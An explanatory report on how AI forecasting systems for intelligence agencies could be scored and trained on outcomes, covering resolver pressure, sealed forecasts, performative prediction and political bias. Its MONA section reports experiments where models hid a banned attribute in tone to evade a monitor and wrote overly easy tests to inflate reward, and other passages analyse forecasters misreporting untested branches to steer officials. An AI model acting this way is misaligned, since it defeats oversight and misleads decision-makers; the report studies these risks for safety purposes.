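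An agency could instead let a model look up secret documents without training on them. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes systems that retrieve documents only when needed and limit analysts to those their jobs require. This keeps the secrets out of the model's parameters, but the model learns nothing from past outcomes. The agency could still use those outcomes to evaluate the model. Cleared staff would score the forecasts inside each compartment and release only an average over a large batch, because anyone who saw the average before and after a single question was added could work out the answer to that question.

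### What the United States planned in 2026

By March 2026, US officials were considering training AI models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, says that language models on classified networks had until then only read secret material, but the Pentagon now planned to have AI companies train military versions of their models on it in accredited data centers. The government would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The account came from a single unnamed defense official.

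In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to begin exchanging AI data and models across their separate secure networks. It also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities, standard methods for testing AI systems, and a classified annex. The public text does not mention forecasts or who should rule on their outcomes. By July, Leidos and CoreWeave were offering to train and fine-tune models in data centers accredited for highly classified work, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions*.

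None of this is training on outcomes. The reported Pentagon plan concerns material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. A model trained to reproduce old assessments would learn to write like the analysts who produced them, including those who wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq. To learn from outcomes, it would also need a record of the forecasts in each report and what then happened. Mandel and Barnes noted in 2014 that intelligence organizations did not routinely keep such records.

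The records would also outlast any one model. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to put their models on its classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, after a dispute over limits on military use. An agency that had trained Anthropic's model on secret outcomes would have lost the benefit of that training when it switched, but could have used the same resolved questions to train the replacement.

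Emil Michael, the official who described the switch, compared the models by user approval and speed. He told reporters that users of the military's Maven system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Money on the answer

Public prediction markets are good examples of how a stake can affect a ruling, because the stakes are visible. In January 2026 the betting site Polymarket had to decide whether the United States had invaded Venezuela. US forces had entered Caracas and seized Maduro in a raid that killed 75 people, according to Quartz. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, because its contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Bettors with millions of dollars at stake objected.

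Polymarket had no obvious reason to favor either side, since sites like it usually match bettors with one another and collect a fee (Slashdot, *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela*, 2026). The main facts were public. The dispute arose because the criteria depended on what the United States intended, and President Trump had said that it would "run" Venezuela. With a final answer of "no", a forecaster who foresaw the raid and gave an invasion an 80% chance would get a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better. One who expected nothing to happen and said 5% would get 0.0025, so training on this ruling would reward the forecaster who understood the situation less well.

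In another case, bettors tried to change the evidence. Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March 2026. Bettors had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count under the rules, so those who had bet "no" needed the object to have been an interceptor fragment.

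Common Dreams' *'Bone-Chilling': Gamblers ‘Vowing to Kill’ Journalist Unless He Changes Iran War Report* (2026) describes repeated demands for a correction, a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to one, and death threats. Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* says a bettor also offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story.

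Fabian refused, went to the police and published an account of the threats. But the pressure nearly worked. In Israel National News' *Journalist faces death threats over missile strike report linked to online bets*, Fabian recalls wondering whether to change the wording, since "it doesn't really matter". Polymarket banned the accounts involved.

The formal decision belonged to holders of a digital token, who vote on disputed outcomes. A holder who had also bet on the strike would be judging their own bet. Bettors also pressured Fabian, because a few sentences in a news blog could influence the vote. Fabian's equivalent in an intelligence service might be a junior officer whose field report determines whether a minister's ceasefire is judged to have failed. That officer would face pressure from superiors rather than gamblers, and couldn't tell the newspapers about it.

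### Pressure on official statistics

Governments have a stake in official figures too. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, despite her four-year term, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged.

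This shows that an official can lose their job for publishing an unwelcome number, and the next official will know that. It doesn't show that anyone altered a figure, before or after. A forecasting system graded on such numbers depends on the independence of the people who compile them. The problem is broader for an intelligence service, because it forecasts the economies and conflicts of countries whose governments may control the statistics much more tightly.

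The revisions also show why criteria should name a particular release. The bureau first estimated June's job growth at 147,000, then revised the estimate to 14,000. A forecast of more than 100,000 would have been judged right in early July and wrong in early August. If the criteria don't say which figure counts, someone can later choose whichever one suits them.

### Seals, outside resolvers and audits

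Fixing the criteria in advance prevents the most obvious manipulation, changing the definition after the result is known, but it can't prevent disputes about cases that nobody imagined. Under the earlier ceasefire criteria, which allow no clash that kills more than 25 people in a day, an army could occupy a border town without firing a shot and the ceasefire would still count as having held. An agency could look for such gaps by inventing several possible outcomes for each question, asking two people to rule on them separately, and revising the wording wherever they disagree.

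Independent resolvers address the incentive. They should work outside both the policy office and the unit that made the forecast, and they shouldn't know the forecast when they rule. For secret events, they might be cleared staff on loan from another agency. McEntarfer's dismissal suggests that a fixed term won't protect resolvers enough if the official with a stake in the ruling can end it early.

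Sealed forecasts deal with a different risk, that someone will edit or lose the forecast once the answer is known. The agency puts each forecast and its criteria in a file and runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. An inspector outside the agency keeps the fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the forecast, and checks it against the file when the agency opens it years later. The file also needs a long random number, because otherwise someone who knew the rest of the wording could work out the forecast by trying all 101 whole percentages until the fingerprint matched.

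An agency could still cheat by sealing forecasts of both 30% and 80% for the same question and later opening only the one that scored better. The inspector should therefore number the files, allow one per question and date, and require the agency to open them all. Sealing forecasts also doesn't ensure that whoever rules on the outcome does so honestly.

Audits can check the rulings directly. If a resolver has slanted 10% of them, a random sample of 30 will include at least one slanted ruling 96% of the time, so an audit is far quicker than waiting for the slant to appear in the scores. But honest experts also disagree, as Canada's did on about one forecast in ten, so the auditor should check which answers the disagreements favor. If at least nine of ten disagreements favor the answer ministers wanted, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a split only about 1% of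 the time.

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, or the staff of a legislature's intelligence committee could do this work. Either would need access to the relevant compartments. Legislators have a political stake, because a ruling may embarrass a government they support or oppose. Their staff should therefore also rule on each sampled question before seeing the forecast or the original ruling.

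When an auditor can't settle a question because no answer is available, the agency should leave it unscored and publish the number of such questions beside the average score. An average from 300 forecasts is less trustworthy if another 900 went unscored, especially if most of those 900 concerned hidden weapons.

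## What happens when policymakers act on the forecast?

Even when outcomes are recorded correctly, scoring can penalize a useful warning if officials act on it. Suppose an armed group has a 70% chance of attacking an embassy if officials do nothing, and a 10% chance if they send extra guards. They send the guards whenever the forecast is 50% or higher, so a forecast of 70% prompts them to act. Nine times in ten, no attack follows, the resolver records a 0, and the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.49.

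The 70% warning has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.45. Reporting 49% would keep the guards at home and leave the risk at 70%, but its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.51² + 0.3 × 0.49² ≈ 0.25. Over 100 such cases, reporting 49% instead of 70% would result in about 70 attacks instead of 10, yet it would score much better.

Here, the risk stays at 70% if the forecast is below 50% and falls to 10% otherwise, so no forecast can match the risk that results from it. Which forecast scores best depends on how certain officials must be before they act.

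| Officials respond at | Expected loss one point below | Expected loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.34 |

If the threshold is 50%, a report of exactly 50%, which does bring the guards, scores slightly better than 49%. If the threshold is 60%, a report just below it scores clearly better than one that brings the guards. Officials probably demand more certainty before an expensive or dangerous response, so outcome scoring may discourage warnings most in those cases.

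Adjusting the forecasts to match the outcomes doesn't help. Only 10% of the events given a 70% chance happen, so an evaluator might treat the system as overconfident and replace each 70% with 10%. Officials would then keep the guards at home, and the risk would return to 70%. Excluding every question on which officials acted doesn't help either, because it would remove the strong warnings from the record. A system could then keep a hard question out of its average by issuing a strong warning.

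### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Sometimes that influence is intended. Doctors forecast a disease partly to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, and analysts warn of attacks for the same reason.

Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on outcomes that its own predictions influenced. They call a model performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes that follow when people act on them. The embassy example has no stable forecast, so retraining would make the forecast swing between 70% and 10%.

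Retraining can converge on a stable forecast if officials react gradually. If the chance that they send guards equals the forecast, p, then the risk of an attack is 0.7 − 0.6p, which equals p at about 44%. A system that reports 44% would be calibrated, but the risk would stay at 44% when officials could have cut it to 10% by sending guards.

A forecaster can therefore score well either by learning how the world works or by making the world easier to predict. In a review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these learning and steering, and a proper scoring rule doesn't distinguish between them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them, so a forecast of 10%,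 60% or 90% would each produce a matching probability of a run. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, however, a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score, and it raises the real probability to about 95%.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a forecast can affect the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule can reward a false report, even if exactly one honest report exists. Suppose the honest forecast of a ceasefire's collapse is 30%, and each ten percentage points added to the forecast add two points to the real risk because both armies read it and prepare. Reporting 23% then gives the best expected Brier score, though the real risk is about 29%. If each ten points add five points to the risk, the best report is 0%, though the real risk is 15%.

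For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make this error as small as the evaluator likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy heavily at some probabilities and barely at others, so a model trained on them might forecast badly over much of the range. For questions with three or more possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can shrink the error to nothing.

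### A forecast for each choice

The usual remedy is to ask for a conditional forecast, such as a 70% chance of an attack without extra guards and a 10% chance with them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such a forecast can be correct whatever officials do with it, provided it affects the outcome only through the choice it is conditioned on. If the group planning the attack hears about the warning and postpones, both numbers can be wrong.

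Conditional forecasts are also more useful to policymakers. Telling the Future argues that a single probability is hard to act on, because people making decisions need to know what would make an event more or less likely.

Only one of the two branches happens. If officials always send the guards, outcomes test the 10% forecast for sending them but never the 70% forecast for not sending them. A system that had said 95% and 10% would have the same record. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that forecast how people will respond to them. If such a system follows a fixed policy, its record can test forecasts about the moves it makes, but can't show how those moves compare with ones it never makes.

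The system can also use the untested forecast to steer officials' decisions. Suppose an attack is 90% likely if officials do nothing and 50% likely if they open talks. If the system reports both figures honestly, officials choose talks and its expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it instead claims that talks would leave a 95% risk, officials do nothing. Its 90% forecast is then accurate, with an expected loss of only 0.09, and nobody ever tests the claim about talks. Boeken and colleagues describe a similar case, adapted from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm.

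In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who both forecasts the outcome and recommends the action. The Brier score then favors recommending a certain disaster over a better option with uncertain results, because the disaster is easier to predict.

### Why some rules need a random choice

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, proved that a strict incentive for honesty about every branch requires the decision-maker to give every action some chance. The evaluator can then divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose officials send guards with probability π, and the expected losses are L₁ with guards and L₂ without. The expected weighted loss is

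π(L₁/π) + (1 − π)(L₂/(1 − π)) = L₁ + L₂.

The officials' probabilities cancel out, so the system gains nothing by influencing the choice, and it does best by being honest about both branches.

If officials ignored 5% of credible warnings at random, the embassy example would have three more attacks for every 100 warnings, which no minister would accept. Each unguarded case would also count 20 times in a system's score, so a handful of cases could dominate it. Randomizing is more plausible for minor choices, such as which of two similar reports an agency follows up first.

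Asking for a recommendation instead avoids the need to randomize. But Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a scoring rule that reliably rewards the best recommendation amounts to giving the expert shares in the decision-maker's success. For a state analytic system, the reward might rise when no attack occurs and fall with the cost of the guards. This would reward the system for recommending guards when they are worth the cost. However, the reward would depend on what officials count as success, which could bring their preferences back into the analysis. In general, the rule also can't strictly reward honesty about the probability of a particular outcome, only about the expected value of the recommended action.

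Competition between forecasters may prevent this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a scoring method in which each forecaster gains only as much as its rivals lose. Steering officials toward an easier question no longer helps a forecaster, because the question is easier for its rivals too. The decision-maker judges each action by its most favorable forecast, so a system that exaggerates the danger of talks can't rule them out if a rival reports honestly. The proof covers forecasters that compete for score, but two copies of one model could still make the same mistake about talks without either losing points to the other.

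An agency can also score the system on facts that its forecast could not have changed. According to Boeken and colleagues, some Covid-19 forecasters predicted only short periods, in which new public health measures would have had little effect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists using outcomes from before the decision as one possible remedy. In the embassy case, the system could forecast whether the group had already acquired explosives, and a later arrest might show whether it had. Evidence of explosives would support the warning but not confirm the 70% forecast, since the group might have had them and still called off the attack.

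### Can AI systems answer "what if" questions?

AI systems seem to be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They are working on a benchmark that should better measure performance on them.

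An accurate conditional forecast may still not tell policymakers whether an action would help. Suppose past records cover 100 serious threats to embassies and 100 minor ones. Guards cut the risk of attack from 70% to 10% for serious threats and from 2% to 1% for minor ones. Officials sent guards in 90 of the serious cases and 10 of the minor ones. There would then have been about nine attacks in the 100 guarded cases and about nine in the 100 unguarded cases. A system that couldn't tell serious threats from minor ones would correctly forecast a risk of about 9% with or without guards, and officials might conclude that guards were useless.

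Policymakers need a causal forecast, which estimates what would happen if they changed their choice and everything that led up to it stayed the same. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) sets up a test of this for time-series forecasting models. It uses simulated data in which a common cause drives both the policy and the outcome. Because the data are simulated, the researchers can calculate the policy's true effect.

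One possible method is to condition the forecast on the common causes too. In the embassy example, separate forecasts for serious and minor threats would show that guards work. Astral Codex Ten notes that ten yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 combinations, too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method also depends on knowing which factors mattered, and an official's real reason for acting may not be in any file.

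In a simulated world, researchers can see what happens both with and without an intervention. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game similar to Civilization. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts later events. Researchers can copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's government, and play on to see what happens.

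In Lee and colleagues' pilot, all nine models in the main comparison had a small positive average "intervention gain" for each of the two changes tested. But Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score rose from 0.169 on the ordinary questions to 0.360 when the condition was a real change of government, which is worse than always answering 50%. With a placebo condition the score was 0.165, so conditional wording alone doesn't explain the worse score. Lee and colleagues describe the experiments as demonstrations. The game's computer opponents follow fixed rules, unlike a government that adapts to its enemies, and newer models may do better.

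Randomized experiments can test causal forecasts in the real world. Language models can predict the results of social science experiments, according to the title of a 2026 Nature paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues that *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites. Success in predicting such experiments would be encouraging, but governments can't randomize whether they answer a threat of war.

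### The argument for approving each step

The best argument for rewarding approval rather than outcomes is that outcome rewards could teach a system to steer events toward its forecasts. Suppose a system gives an 80% chance in March that a ceasefire will collapse by September, then briefs officials every week. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn credit for rewards that arrive later. If developers trained the system on the whole sequence, the September score could reinforce weekly briefs that made a collapse more likely, such as briefs that dwelt on every minor violation until a minister withdrew the ceasefire monitors. Each brief could be accurate, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might see nothing wrong.

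*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes this incentive, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method trains a model to choose each action only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The reward doesn't depend on what actually happens, so a brief that helps to cause a collapse earns nothing from the collapse.

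The most relevant of their three experiments involved loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

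Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never objected. Models trained with MONA did about as well as a model could without using nationality. The experiment suggests that rewarding a model for the results of its writing can make the writing slanted, even when a checker reads all of it.

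In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, which raised its measured reward and made its programs worse. Training with MONA produced better programs, despite a lower measured reward.

The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision using each summary, then graded the summary by how well the copy did. The model being trained learned to convey nationality again. This is a problem for the hindsight ratings described earlier, which made a shopping chatbot more honest. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can reduce sycophancy, but warn that it can reward a series of actions that brings about a favorable result.

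Another drawback of MONA is that it can't teach a system a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. An analytic system could similarly lose credit for a correct forecast that its reviewers found implausible. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of the time with MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

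MONA also doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns approval in a single step. The system still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that its advice will work out well. If the overseer is the official who negotiated the ceasefire, step-by-step approval removes the incentive to slant briefs to steer later events, but adds an incentive to slant them to please the official. The argument therefore supports approval by reviewers with no stake in the policy, which is closer to tradecraft review than to measuring customer satisfaction.

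### Systems that only forecast

A system that issues one number per question, and doesn't brief anyone afterward, has fewer ways to influence events. It can still do so through the number, as in the embassy example, but whether training rewards this depends on the method. In the training loops described earlier, the algorithm compares several drafts of a forecast with the same outcome, so even if officials acted on one of the drafts, no draft gets extra credit for having changed the outcome.

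Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods that hold outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast tend toward honest forecasts if a stable forecast exists. The embassy example has no stable forecast. Training would push forecasts above 50% down and forecasts below 50% up, so they would probably hover around 50%.

Choosing between systems on their live records restores the incentive. If officials regularly send guards in response to one system's 70% warnings but not another's 49% forecasts, the agency will see average losses of 0.45 and 0.25 respectively and may wrongly keep the second system. Testing a new system in the background, where officials don't see its forecasts, has a different flaw. If officials send guards because of the current system's warnings, a background system that predicts this will forecast 10% and have a low expected loss of 0.09. Once the agency promotes it, officials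 will see the 10% forecast, send no guards and face a 70% risk.

Training only on past events removes the reward for steering events, because no new forecast can change an outcome that is already fixed. The argument for MONA is therefore weak for a system trained this way, as long as the agency doesn't also reward it for the results of its briefings. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may still behave in an unwanted way for some other reason after the incentive is removed. But there is no particular reason to expect this training to teach a model to make its forecasts come true.

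The more practical danger is that past outcomes already include the effects of past warnings. If human analysts prompted officials to send guards in nine out of ten cases like the embassy's, attacks followed 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% of the time. A model trained on those cases would learn to forecast 16%. That forecast was right while analysts were giving the warnings, but if the model replaces them, officials will see 16% and leave the embassy unguarded. To avoid this, an agency would have to record what officials knew and did in each case, and train the system to forecast the risk with and without a response.

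## Does scoring for accuracy stop drift toward the conclusions officials prefer?

Economic theory gives good reason to expect scoring to reduce drift. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro modeled news sources that want readers to think them accurate. A reader who can't check a report judges the source partly by whether the report fits what the reader already believes. Sources therefore slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs, even when the readers want only the truth. The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth elsewhere.

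In a simplified example, a minister thinks a ceasefire has a 60% chance of holding and asks an intelligence service whether it will. The minister considers the service equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 80% of the time). If the minister expects honest reports, hearing "it will hold" raises their estimate of the chance that the service is excellent from 50% to about 52%, while hearing "it will collapse" lowers it to about 48%. An ordinary service whose evidence points to collapse can therefore improve its reputation by about four percentage points if it reports that the ceasefire will hold instead.

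If the minister learns the outcome before judging the service, a correct answer raises the chance that the service is excellent to 56%, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. If the ordinary service starts from the minister's 60% and adds its own evidence, it will put the chance of collapse at 73%. Its expected reputation is then 40% if it reports a collapse and 15% if it doesn't. Overall, honesty gives the service a higher expected reputation as long as there is at least a 14% chance that the minister will learn the outcome.

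Honesty is harder to sustain when the minister is more confident. If the minister starts at 75%, contradicting that view damages the service's reputation more, and the service is also less sure of its own evidence. Honest reporting then requires the outcome to become known at least 60% of the time. The Canadian unit described earlier could score 39% of its judgments, which in this example would be enough with the first minister but not with the second.

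An AI system trained only on outcomes seems less prone than either service to drifting toward officials' preferred conclusions, because its reward doesn't depend on what the minister believes. But this protection applies only to claims that outcomes can test, which excludes most explanations.

### Protection from the last failure

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, make a more political case for scoring for accuracy. They argue that US agencies are caught in "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for missing the signs of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and then for reading too much into the evidence about Iraq's weapons. After each failure, an agency tends to change how much evidence it requires before it issues a warning, which does not improve its judgment.

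Suppose an agency warns of 84% of the ceasefires that will collapse, but also raises false alarms about 50% of those that will hold. Ministers complain, so the agency demands more evidence before issuing a warning, and the two figures fall to 50% and 16%. In the standard model of signal detection, with bell-shaped distributions of evidence, the agency is as good at telling the two kinds of ceasefire apart as before. A more skilled agency could catch 84% of the collapses with false alarms about only 16% of the ceasefires that hold.

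Tetlock and Mellers expect this kind of blame to make analysts defend their old judgments and give policymakers the answers they want. If an agency kept a record of its accuracy under rules that both political parties had accepted in advance, it could answer accusations of bias with evidence. Agencies have tended to rely on procedure instead. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) notes that working analysts are often held accountable more for following procedures than for being right.

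The argument that scoring for accuracy would stop this drift is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers had little direct evidence for it. They describe their curves of possible accuracy gains as "purely speculative". They also acknowledge that partisans hold welcome claims to a lower standard than unwelcome ones, which makes it hard to agree on any scoring system.

Scores could help distinguish useful requests for review from political pressure. An official may legitimately ask analysts to take a second look, or may use the same words to press for a different answer, and no commission had clearly defined where politicization begins. An agency could save its forecasts from before and after each such request. If second looks usually made the forecasts more accurate, the requests were useful. If they moved the forecasts toward the official's hopes and made them less accurate, the agency would have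 evidence of politicization that doesn't depend on judging anyone's motives.

### Forecasts that anyone can check

Governments publish both their economic forecasts and the results, so these forecasts are a good test of whether the prospect of being proved wrong keeps forecasters honest. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared forecasts with results in 33 countries and found that the forecasts were usually too optimistic.

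| Years ahead | Average overestimate of the budget balance (% of GDP) | Average overestimate of economic growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

US and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP. That was roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits, so on average both governments were forecasting that their deficits would disappear. In 2001 the White House predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

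Frankel suggests that longer horizons leave more room for wishful thinking because the distant future is more uncertain. Official forecasts were also more optimistic during booms, particularly in countries subject to the euro area's rule that deficits must stay below 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries forecast deficits below the limit every year until the crisis of 2010, even while they were exceeding it. This resembles the earlier example, in which a small bonus for calling an event "likely" pulls forecasts just over the threshold.

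Governments' budget forecasts are not always too optimistic. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s but overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because it had adopted a balanced-budget target that it wanted to be sure of meeting. South Africa and New Zealand also tended to be too pessimistic. Some of the optimism in other countries may not reflect slanted analysis, since a government may publish a forecast as a target while knowing that spending will probably exceed it.

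### When the forecaster has allies

A finance ministry has a reason to flatter its own government. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and reports on their economies, should have less reason, but it depends on its most powerful members. In *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008) studied forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts as their own elections approached.

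Countries that owed the IMF a lot of money received lower inflation forecasts. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting", meaning the IMF may be protecting its earlier decision to lend. An intelligence service whose advice led to a policy could have a similar reason to forecast that the policy will work.

Earlier research on IMF forecasts was mixed. One study found them unbiased for major industrial economies but too optimistic for developing regions, while another found distortions for both groups.

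More recent evidence comes from joint IMF and World Bank reports on poor countries' debts. Staff forecast a country's debt, compare it with fixed thresholds and assign one of four risk ratings, which they may adjust using their judgment. *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2025) examines 1,013 of these reports, covering 78 countries from 2005 to 2024. Countries aligned with the United States tended to receive better ratings, more positive prose and more optimistic debt forecasts than their economies justified, while countries aligned with China tended to receive worse ratings and more pessimistic forecasts.

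A favorable rating alone could be legitimate, since an American ally may be a safer borrower if Washington would rescue it. Forecasts that prove too optimistic are harder to explain this way. The results are provisional, because the researchers still had about 100 reports to code.

Cheng and colleagues don't think anyone has to order this slant. Staff may want to please powerful members, or may have come to share their outlook. The reports have no direct link to staff careers. An AI system could drift for a similar reason if developers trained it on old reports with the same slant.

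### Measured or rewarded

These cases show that the possibility of a later check doesn't prevent slant, but they are weaker evidence about whether rewarding accuracy would. An optimistic budget forecast helps a government avoid an unpopular tax rise now, while the embarrassment comes years later and may fall on its successors. Researchers can calculate the error, but that alone doesn't penalize the forecaster.

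Private forecasters may suffer more for being wrong, but some still show partisan bias. Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert studied professional economists who answered a Wall Street Journal survey, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025). Forecasters affiliated with the Republican Party predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher under Republican presidents, relative to those affiliated with the Democrats. The Republican-affiliated forecasters were also less accurate during those presidencies. The researchers found no such bias in forecasts of inflation or unemployment.

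Lakdawala (2025) explains in *Even professional economists can't escape political bias* that the Journal prints every forecaster's name beside the forecast, and that many of them work for banks and consulting firms whose clients use the numbers. Yet nearly 40 years of public records did not remove the forecasters' political bias. The bias came from their own politics rather than an official's wishes, so this isn't a case of politicization, but it suggests that a public record may be too weak an incentive to overcome a modest preference.

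The difference between measuring accuracy and rewarding it is greater for an AI system than for an economist, because only a reward changes the model. An agency that buys a system trained on readers' ratings and then posts its accuracy on a dashboard is in much the same position as the finance ministries. An agency that trains the system on outcomes gives it a stronger incentive to be accurate than most of these economists had.

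### What independent bodies change

Some governments no longer let the people who benefit from forecasts make them. Since 2000, a rule in Chile has required the government to save money when the economy and the copper price are above their long-run trends. Two panels of experts, rather than officials, estimate those trends. Frankel found no optimistic bias in Chile's forecasts, even in booms. Forecasts made a year ahead underestimated the budget balance by an average of 1.4% of GDP. Frankel credits the panels, but that average covers 1977 to 2009, and more than half of that period was before the rule.

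*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) gives better evidence. It examines 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019, using the fact that they set up independent fiscal institutions in different years. These institutions reduced errors in government growth forecasts within two years, and in revenue and spending forecasts after four to five. The slow improvement fits the idea that governments respond to sustained scrutiny of their reputation. Because of the delay, a minister who sets up an independent scorekeeper for an analytic system may leave office before it has much effect.

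A forecaster's independence doesn't help much if its information comes from the government. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that European Commission and OECD deficit forecasts for 15 European countries shared some of the governments' political bias. The agencies' staff may have absorbed it while trying to extract genuine inside information from the official forecasts. An analytic system that reads cables from the official who negotiated a ceasefire could absorb that official's hopes in the same way.

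Outcome training has an advantage here because a model can learn to correct for biased sources. If finance ministries overestimate the three-year budget balance by 1.5% of GDP on average, a model trained on past forecasts and results can learn to subtract that amount. It could also learn that embassies tend to be too hopeful about agreements they helped to negotiate. This works only if the bias is fairly stable and the training data identify each report's source.

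### Answering for results or for reasoning

Unlike the records of economists and ministries, a randomized experiment can isolate the effect of accountability. Many researchers who study judgment had preferred to hold people accountable for their reasoning rather than their results, fearing that accountability for results would make them too anxious to think well. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning process, both or neither.

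Forecasters held accountable for accuracy were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. The process group was better at sharing knowledge, and their explanations improved readers' forecasts. Forecasters held accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

This is a good reason to combine outcome scores with tradecraft review, particularly because ministers read the explanations as well as the probabilities. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the experiment tested only whether accountability improves accuracy. The forecasters had no minister to please, so it did not test whether accountability helps them resist pressure.

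### How far should a model move toward an official's view?

A well-trained model should sometimes change its forecast when an official states a view, because the official may know something. Suppose officials predicted peace in 60% of the cases where a ceasefire held and in 40% of those where it collapsed. An official's prediction of peace then multiplies the odds that a ceasefire will hold by 1.5, so a forecast of 30% should rise to about 39%. A model trained on those cases would learn to make this adjustment.

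If a new minister predicts peace every time, the prediction carries no information, and the right forecast is still 30%. But the model will report 39% until it has trained on enough outcomes from the new minister's term. Outcome training therefore teaches a system to give officials' predictions as much weight as earlier officials' predictions deserved. An agency could reduce the problem by giving the system the name and record of the official making each prediction, although most ministers leave office before they have made many predictions that can be scored.

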